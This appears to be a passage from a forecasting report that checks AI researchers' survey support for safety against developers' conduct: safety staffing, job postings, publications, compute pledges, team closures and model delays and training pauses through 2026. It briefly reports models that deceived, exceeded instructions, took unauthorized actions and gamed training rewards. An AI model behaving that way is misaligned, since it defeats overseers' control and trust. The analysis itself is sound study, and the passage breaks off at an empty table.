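AI companies' own record can be compared with the base rates from other industries. If survey answers predicted conduct, safety work should have received more people, money and computing power in the years when most researchers wanted more weight on safety. Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from what they can see.

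### Counting people

The best-known estimate of safety staffing comes from a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called her figures a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It adds that the column doesn't explain how she counted safety staff or define a safety role. Five days after the column appeared, a blog post by Intelligibberish, *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), repeated the comparison without mentioning that the estimate was rough.

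Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 safety staff between them. This would be surprising, since Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. It may be true, or the figures for different companies may use different definitions of safety staff.

The definition matters because many employees work on safety for part of their time. If 400 engineers at the four companies each spent a quarter of their week on it, that would equal 100 more full-time staff and raise the share from 3.4% to 4.3%. Counting everyone who works on computer security or removes abusive content would raise it further. Even if the estimate missed as many people as it found, the share would be only 6.8%. The estimate therefore supports the claim that safety staff are a small minority, but it is far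 too imprecise to show whether their share rose or fell in a given year.

OpenAI's growth makes it hard to maintain the share of its staff who work on safety. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had roughly 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, OpenAI would need about 156 more safety staff to keep the same percentage at 8,000.

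Asking companies directly how many safety staff they have has produced very little information. The Future of Life Institute asked in the questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, and the Chinese developer Z.ai appears to have been the only company to give a number. Its answer, "10+", sets no upper limit, and it can't be converted into a share without a figure for Z.ai's total research staff.

### Job advertisements

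Companies do publish the jobs they want to fill. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed openings in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not report a separate figure for safety.

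A company can still be hiring researchers when research makes up a low percentage of its openings. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, so it had about 700 openings, of which about 49 (7%) were in research. If it had advertised 350 jobs a year earlier, with 14% in research, it would have had the same number of research openings. Sales hiring can expand quickly without taking anything away from safety, although it suggests where managers see the most urgent need.

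Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. A company can also advertise to replace someone who has left, so a wave of resignations from a safety team might look like expansion a month later. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-board monitor FirstIn, listed an OpenAI opening for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training" that had been up for 3.2 years by August 2026. OpenAI may have struggled to fill the post, or it may have hired a dozen people through the same advertisement.

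Counts of safety openings depend heavily on how jobs are classified. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found the most safety openings at Anthropic. But the analysis's safety category includes ordinary security engineers, such as those who protect passwords. Jobs in alignment and interpretability, two of the main branches of safety research, fall under "research", including some that involve studying whether models deceive their users.

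The newsletter also reported that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring. But FirstIn lists an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years as of August 2026, so it was probably up when the newsletter made its count. The newsletter found seven research openings at OpenAI, while Epoch AI's percentages imply about 49. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in hiring, but much of it is probably because the two sources categorize jobs differently.

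A third count, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, found 58 "trust and safety" openings at OpenAI in May 2026 and 195 in sales. The sales openings were 29% of the total, so trust and safety made up almost 9%. That is nearly double the safety share of OpenAI's staff in the figures above, but trust and safety teams mostly deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content. The site describes these openings as a requirement for government contracts, "not mission", but gives no evidence of OpenAI's reasons for hiring.

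Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may make it possible to track the share of postings for safety work over time. If the archive includes job descriptions as well as titles, a researcher could define safety work and apply that definition to every posting. Two people should sort the same sample independently, because the trend could easily change depending on how they classify borderline jobs, such as building the software that runs model tests.

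There is even less evidence for Chinese companies. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, covered six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They tabulated work in eight areas, from coding to robots and wearable devices, but safety was not among them. That omission reflects what the analysts set out to study, so it is not evidence of how many safety researchers those companies employ.

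### Publications

Another approach is to count what safety teams produce. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then rounded each estimate to yes or no. He then estimated how the safety share of each company's research had changed over time.

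Safety's share appeared to rise at OpenAI, rise slightly at Google DeepMind and fall steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as "the safety company" came mostly from its work around 2023. But the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the data do not establish a ranking.

Readers of the analysis quickly found a problem with the result for Anthropic. Its alignment researchers publish many posts on a separate website, which Finke had not included. If they moved more of their work there over time, safety's share of the main blog would fall even while they were writing more overall. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would need to make a second version.

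Another reader objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show that it neglects safety. The same reader thought no one could answer the question from public data, because frontier developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

Secrecy of that kind can change the result a lot. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, ten of them on safety. It publishes eight of the safety projects and twelve of the others, so safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. The next year it becomes more secretive and publishes only six of the others. Safety's share of publications rises to 57%, even though the company has started no new safety projects.

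Relying on titles is a further weakness. "Scaling Monosemanticity" is a well-known Anthropic paper on what happens inside a language model, but a newcomer to the field wouldn't guess that from its title. Finke also gave a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year. He suggested counting preprints and weighting them by the number of authors, which would help with the equal weighting but not with secrecy.

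Job advertisements and publications can also show opposite trends. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reported in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* in 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the past year and more at Google DeepMind. Finke found that safety's share of OpenAI's publications rose over roughly the same period. Papers appear long after a company hires the people who write them, so both trends could be real. Neither measure may be precise enough to detect a change, however.

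### Computing power and the 20% pledge

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and a company can keep its whole safety team without giving it enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's own estimate for 13 to 20 July 2026.

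The 6% is safety's share of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. Safety's share of all the company's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, is presumably lower. The estimate also covers only one week, which may not be typical. If Anthropic was training a large new model that week, safety's share would have been unusually low even if safety researchers had everything they needed. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, and their repeated measurements would be much more useful than one week's estimate.

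Someone also has to decide what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition of capabilities research that would still work if companies relabelled projects to avoid limits on it. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A company that reports its own safety spending has the opposite incentive, since a broad definition of safety makes the figure look better.

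Anthropic never promised to reach 6%, but OpenAI made a numerical pledge in July 2023, when it founded a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This pledge is far more specific than any survey answer because it includes a number, a purpose and a deadline.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while giving the problem less than 1% of its computing power by July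 2026.

OpenAI does not seem to have given the team the 20% of computing power it had promised while the team existed. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had closed the team by then, ten months after founding it.

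In August 2024 Sam Altman described the promise differently, as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version covered more, because safety efforts could include testing a chatbot before release as well as research on superintelligence. It also left unclear whether the 20% still referred to the computing resources secured by July 2023.

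The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so it is technically too early to say that OpenAI missed its deadline. But OpenAI has not published what it has spent, and the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists. The pledge looks most like the emissions targets that companies stopped mentioning, which made up 31% of the targets in Jiang and colleagues' study. A forecaster in 2023 should have started below the study's overall success rate of 61%, because computing power was scarce and expensive, and outsiders could not measure how much the team received.

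### Team closures, mergers and new teams

Team closures are easier to date than spending. The table lists some of the best-known changes to safety and ethics teams since 2020, including several expansions. The ethics teams at Google, Twitter and Microsoft worked mostly on problems such as bias, while OpenAI's teams concentrated on the dangers of more capable systems.

| Date | Company and team | What happened | What the company said |
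|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Both leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left; Gebru said Google had fired her | It had accepted Gebru's resignation; it dismissed Mitchell for breaking rules on confidential material |
| May 2021 | Google, AI ethics research | Planned growth | It would double the staff to about 200 over several years |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Laid off nearly all of the team, along with about half the company | It was losing more than $4 million a day |
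| Mar 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Laid off the remaining team during 10,000 job cuts | It had increased responsible-AI staff elsewhere in the company |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Founded | It aimed to solve the problem within four years |
| Oct 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Founded | The team would assess catastrophic risks from its models |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Split up; most staff joined the generative AI group | It would keep investing in responsible AI |
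| Feb 2024 | Google DeepMind, AI Safety and Alignment | Founded, combining existing and new teams | It would include work on the safety of AGI |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Closed as both leaders left | It was integrating the work across its research |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Closed as its leader left; members joined other teams | It supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry |
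| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Closed; all seven members moved to other work | It was a routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, weapons misuse | Advertised for specialists | They would help stop its models assisting with weapons |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, safety teams | Merged with research; the head of safety systems left | Safety teams would report to a vice-president of research and safety |
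| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Reportedly closed; work divided among senior staff | It had not disbanded the team |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI, safety research | Announced the dismissal of three researchers | They had broken policies on sensitive information |

The table isn't a fair sample. The press is more likely to report a team's closure than its hiring of four people, and it covers OpenAI more than most of its rivals. Anthropic's expansion is visible mainly through job advertisements. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's search for people to guard against nuclear, chemical and biological misuse. A forecaster can't use the table to compare how often companies close teams, or to judge whether closures outnumber new teams across the industry.

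It does give a rough rate for OpenAI. Between July 2023 and the start of December 2026, a period of 41 months, the company closed three teams without disputing it, or about 0.88 a year. If closures occur at a steady rate *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is

1 − e^(−*λ*).

That gives about 58%. Counting Preparedness as well raises the chance to 69%. Leaving out both Preparedness and Mission Alignment, a team that promoted OpenAI's mission rather than testing safety, lowers it to 44%. These figures rest on very few events, and closures may not happen at a steady rate. But they show that another closure would not be surprising, and that the forecast can change by 25 percentage points depending on which teams count as safety teams.

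### Departures and dismissals

Resignations are a poor way to measure how many people still work on safety. If the industry had 373 safety staff and ordinary turnover were 10% a year, about 37 would leave annually, most of them quietly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) instead described a week in February when at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly, though for different reasons. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) also reported on safety researchers who resigned that week.

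One of them was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Intelligibberish. His statement is better testimony about the gap between what developers say and do than an anonymous survey answer, because he had worked inside the company and put his name to it. But his resignation didn't close his team or show whether Anthropic would replace him.

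Some people who leave over safety were not working on safety. According to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, before he resigned from Anthropic. His exit reduced the number of people making models more capable.

People who leave one developer may join another. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. That month, Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic and other rivals recruit. Moves like his reduce OpenAI's safety staff but leave the total for the two companies unchanged. Forecasters should therefore specify whether a forecast covers one company or the whole industry.

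Dismissals need separate treatment because the company chose them. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Both sides could be right, since someone can break a rule and also have a valid complaint. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated product staff who broke the same rules. If it only warned them, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

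If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, dismissing three reduced the total by 1.5%. The effect on the remaining staff might be larger, but a headcount wouldn't show it. Comparing anonymous staff surveys from before and after the dismissals could, if both asked people whether they would report a safety problem.

### Telling a cut from a reorganisation

Companies often describe the closure of a safety team as a reorganisation, and sometimes they are right. A small team that works apart from product development can find problems too late to fix them, and moving its members closer to the engineers may give them more influence. To judge whether a closure reduced safety work, a forecaster can check what happened to the team's members, projects, budget and authority over releases.

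A check on team closures should count how many people still work on safety, not only how many kept their jobs. Suppose a company closes a safety team of 20, and five people leave while 15 move to other teams. The company can truthfully say it kept 75% of them. But if only ten still spend their time on safety a year later, it has lost half the team's capacity.

The year in which staffing is checked can change the result, as Microsoft's case shows. Its Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation in October 2022 had left the team with about seven, and that Microsoft had now laid off those who remained. Someone checking in October 2022 could have accepted that most of the staff had simply moved, and would have missed the layoffs five months later. Microsoft's claim that it had added responsible-AI staff elsewhere may well be true,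 but showing that they had taken over the same work would require a count of those people and a description of their duties. Twitter's case was simpler, because nearly everyone on its team lost their job.

Companies usually keep their budgets secret, so the best evidence often comes from former employees. Leike's complaint about computing power appeared while OpenAI was saying that it had ended the Superalignment team to integrate its work into the rest of research. A team can be short of resources for months before it closes, so the closure may only formalize an earlier cut.

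In some cases, a safety team's authority over releases matters more than its size. Mission Alignment had seven members and no formal power to stop a model, so its closure probably had little effect on releases. The July merger could have mattered more. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety. The safety teams would now report to the company's top leadership through someone who was also responsible for producing better models. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

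Later events suggest that the safety teams kept some influence after the merger. Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems in the merger, explained publicly in September why OpenAI had shelved a model that fell short on safety. The Hugging Face break-in had made caution easier to defend by then, so this doesn't prove that the new structure works as well as the old one.

Finally, someone should take over a closed team's work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research when Superalignment closed, but he left for Anthropic three months later. OpenAI called the closure of Mission Alignment a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*. The team's head, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", a job Intelligibberish describes as studying how AI will change the world. All seven team members stayed, which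 fits OpenAI's explanation, but unless someone else took over their task of promoting the mission inside the company, OpenAI had stopped doing it.

Preparedness is the hardest case to classify. Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job when senior staff took over the team's work. OpenAI added that these leaders, including one for the risks of AI that improves itself, all reported to Jain. Judging by what happened to the staff and who took over the work, this looks like a reorganisation. Constantin's main concern was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, which could matter if a model was moderately dangerous in several areas at once. One check would be whether OpenAI still assesses the risks together, and in as much detail as before, in its next few *system cards*, the documents it publishes with its models to report their tests and risks.

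### What the surveys would have led one to expect

About seven in ten researchers wanted more priority for safety in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but Google lost the first of its two ethics leaders a year after the 2019 survey, Twitter and Microsoft cut their teams within months of the 2022 survey, and Meta split up its team the month after the 2023 survey. A reader of the surveys would have expected safety work to grow steadily throughout this period.

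The survey result barely changed between 2019 and 2023, while companies founded some teams and closed others, so it can't help a forecaster predict whether a company will found a team or close one next. A forecaster who expected growth would still have been right several times. Google planned to double its ethics research staff after the two leaders left, and OpenAI founded two safety teams in 2023.

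The surveys also had no question about whether a particular company should have a separate safety team, so a researcher could want more safety work and still approve of Meta's decision to move the staff closer to its products. Many of the people who answered in 2019 might not have thought of Gebru and Mitchell's work on AI ethics as "AI safety".

Google's employees were closer to the decision, but their protest didn't reverse it. More than 2,600 of them signed a letter supporting Gebru, compared with the roughly 3,000 who had signed the Project Maven petition by early April 2018. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled her departure, but Google did not bring her back. Two petitions of similar size at the same company had quite different results, which is a good reason not to treat Project Maven as typical.

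Other information would have been more useful than the surveys. Twitter and Microsoft cut their ethics teams during much larger layoffs, so a forecaster could have watched for signs that the companies needed to save money. OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams closed as their leaders left. A leader's departure is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean a team will close. OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders in July 2024 and lost another leader by spring 2025, but continued for more than a year after that.

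The survey majorities slightly support a forecast that the number of safety researchers will rise, because they suggest that more people want to do the work, and companies are hiring quickly anyway. They give almost no support to a forecast that safety's share of staff or computing power will rise, and none to a forecast that a particular team will still exist in a year.

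## Checking the answers against releases, delays and pauses

Outsiders can find a model's release date far more easily than they can count a company's safety staff. A delay is also better evidence than a statement, because it costs money. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $5 million a day. Holding it back for 30 days would cost $150 million, plus any customers who switch to a rival. Executives can say in a survey that safety matters whether or not they care about it, because saying so costs nothing, but those who don't care are less likely to give up $150 million for it.

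Some delays require little sacrifice, though. An unfinished model can't earn anything, a developer that is short of computing power may be unable to serve more customers, and a company whose current model leads the market has less need to rush out the next one.

Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company delayed a model. They see only that the model isn't out, whether the cause is a safety problem, a bug, a shortage of chips, a marketing plan or a government order. Companies have an incentive to cite safety because it sounds better than admitting to a bug.

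### A coding sheet for delays

Researchers can record the same facts about every release, delay or pause: the model, the date, the stated reason, other plausible reasons, the length of any delay, who made the decision and how close rivals were. It helps to list the other plausible reasons before reading the company's explanation. The length of a delay should run from the planned release date, if anyone reported one in advance, to the date ordinary customers could use the model.

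The sheet below includes cases where a company hurried as well as cases where it waited.

| Case | Stated reason | Other plausible reasons | Length | Who decided | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | Risk of misuse | Publicity | Almost 9 months | OpenAI | No comparable public model |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Safety testing | Product engineering | 7 months after training; no known planned date | OpenAI | None as capable |
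| GPT-4o, May 2024 | – | – | No delay; about a week for the main risk tests | OpenAI | Google event the next day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | "Experimental" release | Hurry to launch | No delay; model card 3 weeks after the model | Google | Close |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Unfinished work; a rival's launch | About 3 weeks | OpenAI | Kimi K2 out that week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Hacking ability | Running costs; publicity | 9 weeks until a similar public model | Anthropic | Behind |
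| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | National security | – | 18 days off the market | US government | GPT-5.6 about to launch |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | Unfinished testing | About 2 weeks | US government and OpenAI | Fable 5 suspended until 1 July |
| Training at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Reputation before a share sale | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Anthropic also pausing, but not publicly |
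| Training at Anthropic, summer 2026 | Models' unauthorised actions | Reputation before a share sale | Several weeks | Anthropic | OpenAI also pausing |
| GPT-6 Astra, Aug 2026 | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | Government review | 27 days from announcement to release; no known planned date | OpenAI | Fable 5 on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept 2026 | Deception; exceeding instructions | Poor product | Cancelled; successor out by mid-November | OpenAI | Close |

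### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had nothing on sale at the time, so waiting cost it little revenue. The case therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to try a staged release, but it doesn't show what the company would give up for safety.

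OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. During those months it also launched ChatGPT and turned GPT-4 into a product, so safety work can't account for all of the wait. It is also uncertain when the wait ended, because Microsoft's Bing had already run on GPT-4 for about five weeks when OpenAI announced the model.

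OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The six months spent on GPT-4 included retraining it to behave better, while the one week spent on GPT-4o covered only one set of tests, so it would be misleading to say that testing fell from six months to one week. GPT-4o was also a smaller step up in ability from the model before it, so testers had fewer new dangers to look for. But the report does suggest that a launch date determined how long testers had. Someone who had read the 2022 and 2023 surveys might have expected testing to determine the launch date instead.

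### Shorter tests and a delay in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, while some testers of GPT-4 had been given months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, since software can try thousands of attacks overnight. Time spent is a poor measure of how thorough testing was without a list of the tests and their results.

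Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (another name for a system card) about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental, but people were already using the model without any safety results to consult. Google may have finished the tests before the launch and written them up late, so the delay is evidence about how it treats disclosure rather than how carefully it tested.

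OpenAI did delay an open-weight model that summer, one that anyone can download and run. Sam Altman announced the postponement in July, a few days before the planned release. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, Samaa TV reported. The model came out on 5 August.

The safety explanation is plausible, because a company can't repair a downloaded model the way it can repair a chatbot on its own servers. OpenAI later published a study in which its researchers deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, to see how much harm someone else could do with it. But this was the second delay in four weeks, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2 the same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its model in response. Both motives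 could have contributed to the delay, and the sheet can record both.

### Models held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. The main concern was hacking. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could find weaknesses in their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

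Anthropic also benefited from the decision. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time the company had published a model card without selling the model, and that the card was 244 pages long. That is a lot of publicity for a product most people couldn't buy. A very large model is also expensive to run for millions of users. Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of a model that led on published benchmarks. On 9 June it released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

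Fable 5 was on the market for three days before Anthropic suspended it. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't comply without disabling the model for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. Because Anthropic was obeying an order it disputed, the suspension isn't evidence of the company's priorities.

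GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch, the first time it had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI gave access to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, and said it did not want this to become usual. The general release followed on 9 July. The restriction lasted about two weeks, but OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, Fortune (2026) reported, so the request may have delayed the release very little. A White House official later disputed that the company had needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

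OpenAI voluntarily slowed Astra down in August. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers, but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would otherwise have come out, so the true delay could be longer or shorter than the 27 days between the two announcements.

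Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model, which OpenAI shelved in September, was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A model like that is both dangerous and a bad product if it exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, so it still had a strong model to sell.

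The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. A forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October was wrong, though a forecast of something better than GPT-6 Astra before December was right. Treating the cancellation as evidence of a general slowdown would overestimate its effect.

### Pauses in training

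A pause in training can delay several later models, but it is even less visible to outsiders than a postponed launch. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

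Accounts of the pause describe its size differently. Reuters' Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development", while eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout. A forecast about a "pause" should specify what kind of training has to stop and how much of it.

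Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). That is small for a company reportedly hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion. The lasting cost may be larger, because OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

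Anthropic, too, paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the environments, or practice tasks, that it considered riskiest. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had resumed most of this work by the end of August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also disclosed earlier interruptions. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features.

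A count of delays based on news coverage would have missed those steps for months, and it would also have been wrong about August. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some of their training. The statements are compatible because the first concerned halting a model altogether and the second only particular environments. But anyone who coded Anthropic as "not pausing" in mid-August would have underestimated its caution, so a say-do gap can also mean that a developer is more cautious than its statements suggest.

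### How often a developer holds back a flagship

A fair rate has to count ordinary launches as well as famous delays. For OpenAI, a reasonable list of flagships starts with GPT-4 and leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialised versions:

- 2023 to 2025: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.
- 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

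The count is 15 models, including the one OpenAI never released. A "safety hold" means the company itself postponed, withheld or cancelled a model and gave safety as the main reason. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra qualify, so the rate is 2 in 15, or 13%. The open-weight model doesn't count because it was not a flagship.

With so few cases, the margin-of-error formula for surveys gives a lower limit of −4%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula works better for small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of models and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

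[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| What to count | Holds | Models | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own safety holds | 2 | 15 | 13% | 4% to 38% |
| The same, plus GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 | 4 | 15 | 27% | 11% to 52% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 0% to 30% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2 | 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 3 | about 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |

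The last row assumes that Anthropic produced about as many flagships as OpenAI over the period and held back one, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's total depends on which of its frequent updates count as flagships. OpenAI's rate doubles if GPT-4's long testing and the government's request over GPT-5.6 count as holds, so decisions about how to classify cases matter about as much as chance.

OpenAI seems to have become more cautious in 2026, but this could be chance. If two holds fell at random among the 15 models, the probability that both would be among the six from 2026 is (6 × 5)/(15 × 14), or about 14%. The table's intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that releases are independent. OpenAI's two holds came less than two months apart, under the same managers and after the same break-in.

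Quiet delays, by contrast, make the count too low. A company that postpones an unannounced launch by two weeks for extra tests has no need to tell anyone, so the delay is missing from the count. The figures are therefore rates of *publicly known* holds, which are usually what a forecast can be scored on.

For a developer like these two, a sensible starting point is about a 10% chance of a hold for each flagship. Over a year with six flagships, the chance of at least one hold would be 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), assuming the holds are independent. Long holds are rarer. Apart from the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mythos Preview is the only flagship in the count that a company is known to have kept from the public for more than a month on safety grounds.

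### What caused the restraint in 2026

OpenAI had no publicly known safety holds on a flagship model from 2023 to 2025, then had two in 2026. The survey majority for safety was steady over that period, so it can't explain the change. But staff and executives also began to speak more openly in the summer of 2026, most clearly in the July petition "Pacing the Frontier". The order of events helps separate the petition's influence from other causes.

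| Date in 2026 | Event |
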